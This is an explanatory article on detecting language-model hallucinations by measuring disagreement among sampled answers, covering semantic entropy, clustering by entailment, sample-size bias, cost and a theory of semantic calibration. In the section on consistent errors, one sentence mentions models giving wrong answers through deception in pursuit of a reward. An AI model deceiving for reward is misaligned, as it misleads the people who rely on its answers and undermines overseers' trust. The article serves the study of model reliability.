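# Can a language model's disagreement with itself reveal its errors on new tasks?

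## The idea of checking a model against itself

A large language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. It usually picks each piece partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency detectors ask a model the same question several times and score the risk of error by how much the answers disagree. They need no examples that a person has marked right or wrong, so researchers propose them for new tasks, where such examples seldom exist.

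A model's answers about the cancer drug sotorasib show the behaviour that these detectors look for. The drug acts on a mutant form of the protein KRAS known as G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, given identical instructions each time, sometimes named G12C as the target and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Someone who asked only once would see one fluent answer and have no reason to doubt it.

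Public chatbots' answers also vary. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned leading chatbots daily for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Some of these may not be due to chance, since a company may update its chatbot from one day to the next, and the charity also counted changes that followed from rewording a question. The detectors discussed here isolate chance by sampling repeatedly from the same model with the same prompt.

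### How a model produces its answers

Models write in tokens, fragments of about three or four characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives two examples of how the probabilities can differ. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally probable, and the one drawn is likely to be untrue of the person in question.

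A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at temperature 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the likeliest token is drawn more often. At 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token.

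Most detectors use two temperature settings, a low one for the answer under test and a high one for the samples. Manakul and colleagues generated the answer under test at temperature 0 and then drew 20 more at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues graded one answer from temperature 0.1 and measured disagreement among ten from temperature 1. More recently, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also compared a fixed answer with high-temperature samples. These high-temperature samples are called the sampled answers. They come from one model and one prompt and differ only in the random choices. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) showed by experiment that their temperature is a compromise, because the samples hardly differ if it is too low and the model makes extra mistakes if it is too high.

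A model's probabilities come from training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve tasks, which produces a post-trained model, the kind the public uses in chatbots. This second stage changes the probabilities from which answers are sampled, so a detector that works on a base model may not work as well on its post-trained version. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a plain-language account by OATML, the Oxford group behind the sotorasib example, reports that the method works with and without instruction training, though the models involved, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

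### From a vote to a warning

Repeated sampling began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled 40 such chains for each question and kept the most common final answer. One example asks how far Henry cycled between his two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he stopped first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. When the model took the most likely token at every step, it answered 40. Two sampled chains used different calculations and both reached the correct answer of 25. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

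Wang and colleagues suggested that the gain arises because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. The vote can therefore succeed even where the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. Out of 40 samples, about 12 would be correct. If the other 28 are spread across many different numbers, 12 is enough to win. If 15 of them give the same wrong number, the vote returns that number. The guide adds that accuracy rises steadily with more samples, but this cannot hold for every question, because when the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more certain to pick it.

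The same experiments also suggested a way to detect errors. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model gave to the whole chain. This did not improve accuracy (74.1%, against 74.4% for unweighted votes), because the model gave right and wrong chains similar probabilities. But the share of chains that agreed with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

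Their count worked only for answers from a fixed set, such as numbers, which a program can match exactly. In 2023 two groups extended the idea to free text. Kuhn and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer and "London" as another. They measured the spread across these groups with a quantity they called semantic entropy. Manakul and colleagues checked each sentence of a generated passage against other passages from the same prompt, expecting invented facts to vary between passages. In their 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to a wider range of models and subjects.

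### Errors that change and errors that stay

Disagreement can reveal only errors that vary. An arbitrary error is a wrong answer that changes when the model answers the same question again. Farquhar and colleagues call this a confabulation, and the G12D answer is one. A consistent error is a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across samples. Farquhar and colleagues do not count wrong answers as confabulations when they come from false beliefs common in the training text, deception in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. The detector assigns a low risk whenever the samples agree, whatever the source of the error.

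Whether an error looks consistent or arbitrary depends partly on how many times one samples the model's answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, five samples will all be that answer about a third of the time, and ten samples about a tenth of the time.

Both patterns occur in current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, running each prompt six times. One task was to count the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when success required getting all of 16 tries right, four on each of four versions of a task. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on this stricter measure came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it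 failed in only some.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 97.9% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of succeeding all four times, so almost all its failures were on tasks it failed every time. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%, which leaves far more variation for a detector to find. These figures need some care because a model that is never right may still give a different wrong answer each time, and because the researchers picked their tasks because models failed on them.

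### Why new tasks come without labels

The obvious alternative is to train a second program to predict the model's mistakes, using enough answers labelled right or wrong. Labelling takes a lot of work. To test their detector, Manakul and colleagues had people judge 1,908 sentences of machine-written biography as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. Where two people judged the same sentence, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.595 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

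Even easy questions need careful checking before they can be used to test a model. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of tasks that took people a median of a minute and a half to solve. They dropped 64 groups because fewer than three of four human solvers got the main question right, and another 115 after an audit found faults such as ambiguous wording or an inaccurate reference answer, which left 136. A hospital or law firm that gives a model a new kind of document has usually done none of this work, and for some questions no person knows the answer.

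Labels from an older task are a doubtful substitute for labels from the new one. A program trained on them relies on the new errors resembling the old ones, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that in new situations they often do not. Self-consistency detectors avoid this problem because they are label-free, meaning that they use no examples from the task marked right or wrong. They can still depend on other labels. Kuhn and colleagues decided which answers share a meaning by using a small language model trained on labelled sentence pairs unrelated to the test questions.

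### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and researchers need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. Suppose a model has answered five questions, and each score is the share of samples that contradict the main answer.

| Answer | Risk score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | yes |
| B | 0.1 | yes |
| C | 0.3 | no |
| D | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.7 | no |

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher risk score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, the wrong and right answers form six pairs. E outranks all three right answers, and C outranks A and B but not D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If C were instead a consistent error, with a score of 0.0, it would tie with A, which counts as half, and rank below B and D. The AUROC would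 then fall to 0.58.

Coverage is the share of questions a system still answers after withholding those the detector flags. With all five answers shown, accuracy is 60%. Withholding E lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy to 75%. Also withholding D, which is correct, lowers accuracy to 67%. Accuracy reaches 100% only at 40% coverage, when just A and B are left. A claim that a detector improves accuracy therefore means little unless the coverage is also given.

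A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If 80% of the samples agree on each of a hundred questions, and that share is used as the confidence, a calibrated system is right on about 80 of them. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.83. A reviewer can therefore use a detector with a good AUROC to decide which answers to check first, but still not know how many errors remain among the rest.

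### The argument for using disagreement on new tasks

The case for self-consistency detectors comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Sampled answers can be compared by meaning, and so show how the model's belief is spread.
2. The more the answers agree, the likelier they are right.
3. This holds on tasks for which nobody has labels.

Therefore, flagging disagreement catches errors on new tasks.

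"Belief" in premise 1 only needs to mean the probabilities the model gives to different meanings. If the model would answer G12C in 60% of samples and G12D in 40%, a handful of samples gives a rough estimate of that split, provided there is a reliable way to tell when two answers mean the same thing.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim that the sampling procedure does not guarantee. Agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are, but whether they concentrate on the truth depends on what the model learned. When a model makes the same error consistently, its samples agree on a wrong answer. The premise can still hold on average if such errors are rare enough among the answers on which the samples agree.

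Premise 3 is hard to test directly. Researchers can run a label-free detector on an ungraded task, but they cannot compute its AUROC or check its calibration there without finding out which answers were right. They therefore have to use tasks that already have labels, hide the labels from the detector, and use them afterwards to score it. They can only infer from these results how well the detector would work on a truly new task, and that inference is only as good as the resemblance between the labeled tasks and the new one.

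## From sampled answers to a risk score

Premise 1 holds only if a program can tell when two answers mean the same thing and a handful of samples fairly represent all the answers the model might have given. Semantic entropy is the best-known method that depends on both assumptions.

### Semantic entropy step by step

To exclude very unlikely tokens from the sampled answers, Farquhar and colleagues limited the choice at each step to the 50 most likely tokens, and among those to the top ones that together made up 90% of the probability. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to such settings.

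A second program then sorts the answers into clusters by meaning, using a relation called entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same cluster only if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. The word "Paris" alone can't be true or false, so the program reads each answer together with the question.

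The program takes the answers in the order they arrive. The first one starts a cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, adds it to the cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does.

The next step is to assign each cluster a share of the probability. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives these two answers equal values. They add up the values within each cluster and divide by the total across all clusters, so that the shares sum to one.

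Semantic entropy is the entropy of those shares. With k clusters whose shares are p₁ to pₖ, it is

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

The entropy is zero when all the answers fall in one cluster, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more clusters. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of clustering with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when the three answers are counted separately and 0.33 when the two Paris answers share a cluster.

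For models whose token probabilities are not revealed, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a discrete version, which sets each cluster's share to the fraction of sampled answers in it. This version seems to lose little. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of share on five models of up to 12 billion parameters and found them nearly identical on average. Token probabilities helped mainly when a very rare meaning happened to be sampled, because they gave it less weight.

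Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times. Seven answers mean KRAS G12C, two mean G12D and one names a different protein. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the three terms of the formula are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 0.80. The table compares this split with other ways ten answers could be divided. Its last column gives the semantic confidence, the share of answers in the largest cluster.

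| Sizes of the meaning clusters | Semantic entropy (nats) | Semantic confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

If the model worded all ten answers differently, entropy computed over exact wordings would be 2.30 in every row. This would falsely indicate disagreement in the first row, where all ten answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning.

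The table also shows that entropy and semantic confidence can rank questions differently. An even split between two meanings has lower entropy than the 7, 2, 1 split, so a detector based on entropy would give it a lower risk score. Yet at most half of the evenly split answers can be right if the two meanings exclude each other, while up to 70% can be right in the 7, 2, 1 split. Entropy measures how varied the answers are, which is related to, but different from, the chance that the main answer is wrong.

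The formula has changed since 2023. The original estimate averaged −ln p over the clusters, giving each cluster equal weight regardless of size. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 1.42, because the one answer in the smallest cluster counts as much as the seven in the largest. In their plain-language account, Farquhar and colleagues report much better results from weighting each cluster by its share. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

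### Where clustering goes wrong

Two-way entailment separates answers that differ only in how much detail they give. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the program put them in different clusters and the detector flagged the question, even though the model's main answer was correct.

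The system can also make the opposite mistake and merge answers that differ. Asked what encephalitis is an inflammation of, a model might answer "brain" or "central nervous system". Farquhar and colleagues found that their system treated these as the same, although they are different answers to this question. A wrong merge lowers the score and can hide a real disagreement. For anyone relying on the detector to catch errors, that is worse than a wrong split, which raises the score and causes a false alarm, as with the date.

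Relaxing the test fixes some splits. For facts taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1998" matches "1 October 1998". But "1998" also matches "3 March 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998", so the relation is no longer transitive.

That breaks an assumption behind the clustering program, which compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, points out that without transitivity the clusters can depend on the order of the samples. For example, if a missing day or month matches anything, the answers "2000", "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000" can form either one cluster or two. If the bare year comes first, both dates join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If the January date comes first, the February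 date cannot join its cluster and the entropy is 0.64.

*HEDGE* (2025), a detector for models that answer questions about images, avoids this by merging all answers connected by a chain of matches, so their order makes no difference. But under the loose date rule, the answer that gives only the year would always put the January and February answers in the same cluster.

No general rule can settle such cases, since what counts as the same answer depends on the use. A historian may need the day, while a quiz player may need only the year. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, had GPT-5-mini group answers by clinical meaning. The model was told to group answers that recommended the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommended different drugs or drug classes. Atorvastatin and simvastatin are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply. If a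 model recommended each drug five times, the semantic entropy would be 0 if the answers were grouped together and 0.69 if they were separated. The study argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is fair in practice, but two reasonable groupings can give very different scores.

### Three tools for comparing meanings

Researchers mostly use one of three tools to decide whether answers match. The first is an entailment model, a small language model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The second is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same labeling. The third turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups answers whose embeddings are close enough.

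Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model's decisions were right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied passage. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues later preferred GPT-3.5 as a judge because it agreed well with human raters. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that put the accuracy of such judges at about 94% on short factual questions. Most of the mistakes were failures to group long-winded refusals together.

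McCabe and colleagues ran a harder comparison. They had GPT-4 Turbo write questions with several possible right answers, giving it "Name a continent on Earth" as an example. They collected 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini and had a person sort them by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs that each tool classified the same way as that person.

| Tool | Questions whose answers had several meanings | Questions whose answers all had one meaning |
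|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Language model as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, tight threshold | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, loose threshold | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The right-hand column matters most for false alarms. The correct entropy there is zero, but the entailment model wrongly separated 11% of pairs and the judge 20%. Moving one answer out of ten into its own cluster separates 9 of the 45 pairs, also 20%, and raises the score from 0 to 0.33. The judge did better than the entailment model on another measure of agreement, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Embeddings did worst when the threshold was loose. They measure how similar two texts are, and very similar texts can still differ in meaning.

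For very short answers, even a good entailment model may not be worth using. Chejarla first compared answers by exact text, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, and then repeated the analysis with a small entailment model. On two sets of trivia and search questions, the entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. In a check of 200 pairs of answers that the model had treated as the same, 8% were clearly wrong. Exact matching cannot merge two different names, though it would fail on full sentences.

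Tuning these tools can also reintroduce the need for labels. *HEDGE* sets its embedding threshold to the value that gives the best AUROC, which it can compute only from answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues chose an entailment model for their biographies partly because it gave a higher AUROC on training examples. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* instead fixed its similarity threshold at 0.75 after native speakers had assessed the results. This requires people to judge meaning, but they don't have to know which answers are true. On an ungraded task, a detector can work without labels only if its settings come from this kind of check or from an earlier task.

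### Scoring similarity without hard clusters

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers means the same thing. A strict test puts "apple" and "granny smith" in separate clusters, just as it does "apple" and "house". *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue for a score that accounts for degrees of similarity.

The problem grows with answer length, because longer answers contain more details that can differ. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave answers averaging 4.1 words on common question sets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B. On one of those sets, longer answers tended to form more clusters, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In the extreme case, every answer forms its own cluster. Ten samples then give a discrete semantic entropy of 2.30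 on every question, so the detector cannot rank the questions.

Kernel Language Entropy starts from a table of similarities between all the answers, scaled so that its diagonal sums to one. It then computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which describe how many distinct patterns the table contains. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two equal clusters. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. If the answers mean the same, s is 1 and the entropy is zero. When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups, the eigenvalues are each cluster's share of the answers, so the method includes semantic entropy as a special case.

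To fill in the table, Nikitin and colleagues run an entailment model on each pair in both directions, scoring entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. They add the two scores and use the sum as the strength of the link between the two answers in a network. They then apply a formula for how heat spreads through a network, so that answers count as more similar if they also have neighbours in common. On 60 combinations of models and question sets, this method outperformed semantic entropy overall. With Llama 2 70B Chat, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.62 to 0.76 on arithmetic word problems, but with Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, it fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

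Nguyen and colleagues take a simpler approach, based on another way of writing discrete semantic entropy. For each answer, find the share of samples that agree with it, including itself, and take −ln of that share. The average over all the answers is the semantic entropy. In the 7, 2, 1 example, seven answers contribute 0.36 each, two contribute 1.61 and one contributes 2.30, which averages 0.80. Their semantic nearest-neighbour entropy replaces the count of agreeing answers with a sum over all n answers that depends on how similar each one is:

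SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers and τ is a constant that controls how much extra weight close matches get. The exponential makes an answer's nearest neighbours dominate its sum, so one unusual sample affects the other answers' terms less than it would affect a plain average. The score can be negative, and only the order of the scores matters. It beat semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation with recent small models. Although the method has "semantic" in its name, its best similarity measure was word overlap, specifically the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order.

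The studies disagree about which graded measure is better. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the heat version of Kernel Language Entropy did worse than discrete semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods on five models and put Kernel Language Entropy in the top group, nearest-neighbour entropy sixth, and ordinary semantic entropy between seventh and eleventh. One result in that ranking is a problem for premise 1, because an entropy over exact wordings, which does not compare meanings, came third or fourth, ahead of semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had found the reverse on older models. Graded similarity seems to help when answers are longer than a few words, but the evidence does not yet show which way of measuring it is best.

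### How many samples are enough

Even with perfect clustering, premise 1 would still have a problem, because ten samples often miss some of the answers a model could produce. An answer with a probability of 10% has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten samples. That chance is 59% with five samples and 12% with twenty.

Missing answers make the entropy estimate too low. Suppose a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33. In about a third of runs, all ten samples agree and the estimate is zero. In some others, the rarer meaning appears too often and the estimate is too high, but the average over all runs is still only about 0.27.

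McCabe and colleagues found the same bias in practice. They used the semantic entropy of 100 samples as a proxy for the true value and found that the discrete score from typical sample sizes was lower on average. Their correction comes from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. The number of species caught exactly once helps them estimate how many remain uncaught. Similarly, many meanings that appear only once in a set of samples suggest that others have not yet appeared.

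The basic calculation, known as the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of meanings seen exactly once by the number of samples and subtracts the result from one. In the 7, 2, 1 example, one meaning appears once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. (Coverage here refers to meanings, not to the share of questions a system answers.) Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 3.3 meanings.

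The correction first multiplies each observed share by the coverage, giving 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09 here, which leaves some probability for meanings the sample missed. It then divides each term of the entropy formula by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear at least once in ten samples. This chance is almost one for the largest cluster. For the smallest it is about 0.61, so its term grows by nearly two-thirds to account for similarly rare meanings that did not appear. The correction raises the total entropy from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

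Good–Turing makes no correction if no meaning appears exactly once, and it requires dividing by zero if every meaning does. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. With ten samples, the combined version came closest to the 100-sample value for all five models on all four question sets. On biomedical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it cut the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

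The correction can also overshoot. On three questions to Gemma 3 12B, a very rare meaning appeared among the first ten samples. The formula counts such a meaning as evidence of many more, so its estimates were about ten times too high. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) instead fits a distribution to the cluster counts that allows for meanings not yet seen.

Such corrections can do little when all the samples agree. The Good–Turing entropy estimate is then zero, because there is one meaning and no singletons. The combined version can be above zero only if the entailment model assigns some probability to the answers differing in meaning, which is not evidence of a missing meaning. A model that would give a different answer one time in ten will still appear certain in about a third of ten-sample runs, because all ten answers will agree.

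On some tasks, the entropy keeps rising even with many samples. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) sampled formal specifications, precise statements of what a program should do, for 161 coding tasks and grouped the equivalent ones. The average entropy was 1.44 bits with 5 samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50, where one bit is 0.69 nats. Part of the early rise occurs because five samples cannot give more than 2.32 bits. Writing specifications differs from answering ordinary questions with short answers, but these results show that a semantic entropy figure means little without the number of samples.

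A biased score can still rank risky answers above safe ones, though, which is all a detector has to do. Farquhar and colleagues say in their plain-language account that about five samples are plenty. Chejarla's tests on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly support this. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.733 with three samples, 0.765 with five and 0.784 with ten, so going from five samples to ten added only 0.019.

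This improvement may come partly from finer scores as well as better estimates. Three answers can form only 3 combinations of cluster sizes, five can form 7 and ten can form 42, so the discrete score gives many questions the same value. Chejarla also broke ties using the confidence that the models stated in words, which added 7.5 points with three samples, 5.9 with five and 4.5 with ten. Stated confidence carries information of its own, but we would expect its benefit to shrink with more samples if ties were part of the problem.

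Drawing the same number of samples for every question also wastes computation on easy ones. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with a margin of uncertainty and keeps sampling until that margin falls below a limit the user sets. A looser limit requires fewer samples but gives a less precise score.

The two abilities behind premise 1 are not equally reliable. Programs can usually match short factual answers by meaning, but they make enough mistakes to produce false alarms. Five or ten samples can distinguish a model that keeps changing its answer from one that rarely does, but they measure poorly how the model's probability is spread across meanings, especially unlikely ones.

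### What it costs

Farquhar and colleagues estimated in 2024 that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer. They assumed about five samples, with the rest of the computing used to compare them. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that published versions use 5 to 20 extra answers per question, which multiplies the computing accordingly.

The number of comparisons depends on how much the answers vary. If all ten mean the same thing, the program only compares the other nine with the first. If all ten differ, it compares all 45 pairs, checking entailment in each direction. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) gives a worst case of 55 pairs when the clustering also includes the original answer. Kernel Language Entropy adds a calculation whose number of steps grows with the cube of the number of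 answers, which Nguyen and colleagues call impractical at large scale. For ten answers, though, it takes on the order of a thousand elementary steps, far fewer than generating a single token.

When a small entailment model compares the sampled answers, generating the samples takes most of the computation. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) timed a related method on Llama 3 8B and found that generating answers took most of the extra time. Using a large language model as the judge increases the share spent on comparisons, since each one is another call to a large model.

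Chejarla gives the newest prices, from November 2026. Averaged over the eight models, a thousand plain answers cost $0.07, while semantic entropy cost $0.35 per thousand questions with five samples and $0.71 with ten. These are almost exactly five and ten times the price of plain answers, because comparing the samples by exact text matching cost almost nothing. Generating a separate low-temperature answer to show the user, as Farquhar and colleagues did, adds the cost of one more answer. The models in these tests gave short answers with little or no reasoning. A model that reasons at length before answering has to repeat that reasoning for every sample, so the multiple stays the same but each answer costs much more.

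## Why agreement should track correctness at all

Premise 2 is that the more a model's sampled answers agree, the more likely they are to be right. Learning to predict text does not obviously make this true. Pretraining teaches a model to give a higher probability to the next token of a document, whether or not the document is accurate. No step compares the spread of the model's answers to how often they are right.

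Calibration is easiest to explain for multiple-choice questions. If the model has to reply A, B, C or D, the letter is the next token, and base models are usually well calibrated on next tokens. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain, because the probability of an answer is spread over many wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and pretraining never computes the total. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why these totals might be calibrated anyway and tests it on dozens of models.

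### Semantic calibration

Their definition starts from semantic confidence. The majority answer is the one in the largest meaning cluster, even if that cluster holds less than half the samples. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence c,

P(majority answer is right | semantic confidence = c) = c

So the most common answer is right 70% of the time when 70% of samples agree on it, and 40% of the time when 40% agree.

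Calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on law. It also depends on the rule for grouping answers, so a model may be calibrated under one reasonable rule and not under another.

### How predicting text could produce it

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model gives its most likely answer a total probability of 70% across all wordings, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. A simple adjustment would then lower the loss. Whenever the confidence is 70%, the adjustment would scale down the probabilities of that answer's wordings until they sum to 60%, and scale up everything else to fill the gap.

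When the favourite is right, this raises the loss by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154 nats. When it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. Since the favourite is right 60% of the time, the average loss falls by 0.023. The adjustment doesn't require knowing which favourites are wrong, because it is the same for every question at that confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement, because it consists of a very large number of small changes that each reduce the loss.

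The gain shrinks quickly as the model gets closer to calibration. If the favourite were right on 69% of the questions instead of 60%, correcting the confidence would save only about 0.0002 nats, a hundredth of the saving at 60%. The argument therefore rules out large calibration errors better than small ones.

However, a model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin the adjustment with its first token, before it has given any answer. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model would answer "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.3. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it can begin its response in only three ways.

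| First word | Original probability | Chance of then answering Canberra | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0.343 |
| "The" | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.524 |
| "Sydney" | 0.100 | 0.0 | 0.133 |

The last column is each original probability multiplied by 1 − 0.357g, where g is the chance in the third column, then rescaled so that the results sum to one. The 0.357 comes from the size of the adjustment, here from 70% to 60%. The same rule applies at every later token. After "The", it lowers the chance of answering Canberra from 0.6 to 0.49, so the total chance of answering Canberra is 0.343 + 0.524 × 0.49 = 0.60, as intended.

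The adjustment is simple only if the model can already estimate the third column, which means predicting the answer each opening will lead to, whether or not that answer is correct. This seems easy for a question about a capital city, but it may be impossible for a long calculation, because the model often cannot predict its final answer before doing the working. On this account, short factual answers should be calibrated, but step-by-step reasoning may not be.

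### What is proved and what is assumed

Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one part of the argument. For any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping answers, the model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. The proof does not establish whether any real model meets these conditions.

It is an assumption that real base models come close to meeting these conditions, meaning that pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment unused. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues offers some support. Roughly, it shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then the best network of a slightly larger size has little left to gain from them. Actual training may not find the best network, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

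The link between foreseeing an answer and learning the adjustment is partly proved. Given the chances in the third column of the table, a small circuit added to the model can compute the adjusted probabilities. The model could therefore represent the adjustment, but this doesn't prove that training would produce it.

Strictly, the argument also covers only the text the model trained on. No developer pretrains a model solely on trivia questions, so Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that the training text is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on each test set. They expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception from its training text may repeat it with high confidence, and reducing the loss on that text would not correct it.

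These steps imply that a base model should be calibrated on a task if, after a little extra training, it can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can test this condition without labels because the test compares the model only with itself. That makes the test useful for a new task, but it does not show that the task resembles the training text, which the argument also requires.

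### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics sets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt began with five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, by reasoning step by step. They used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.

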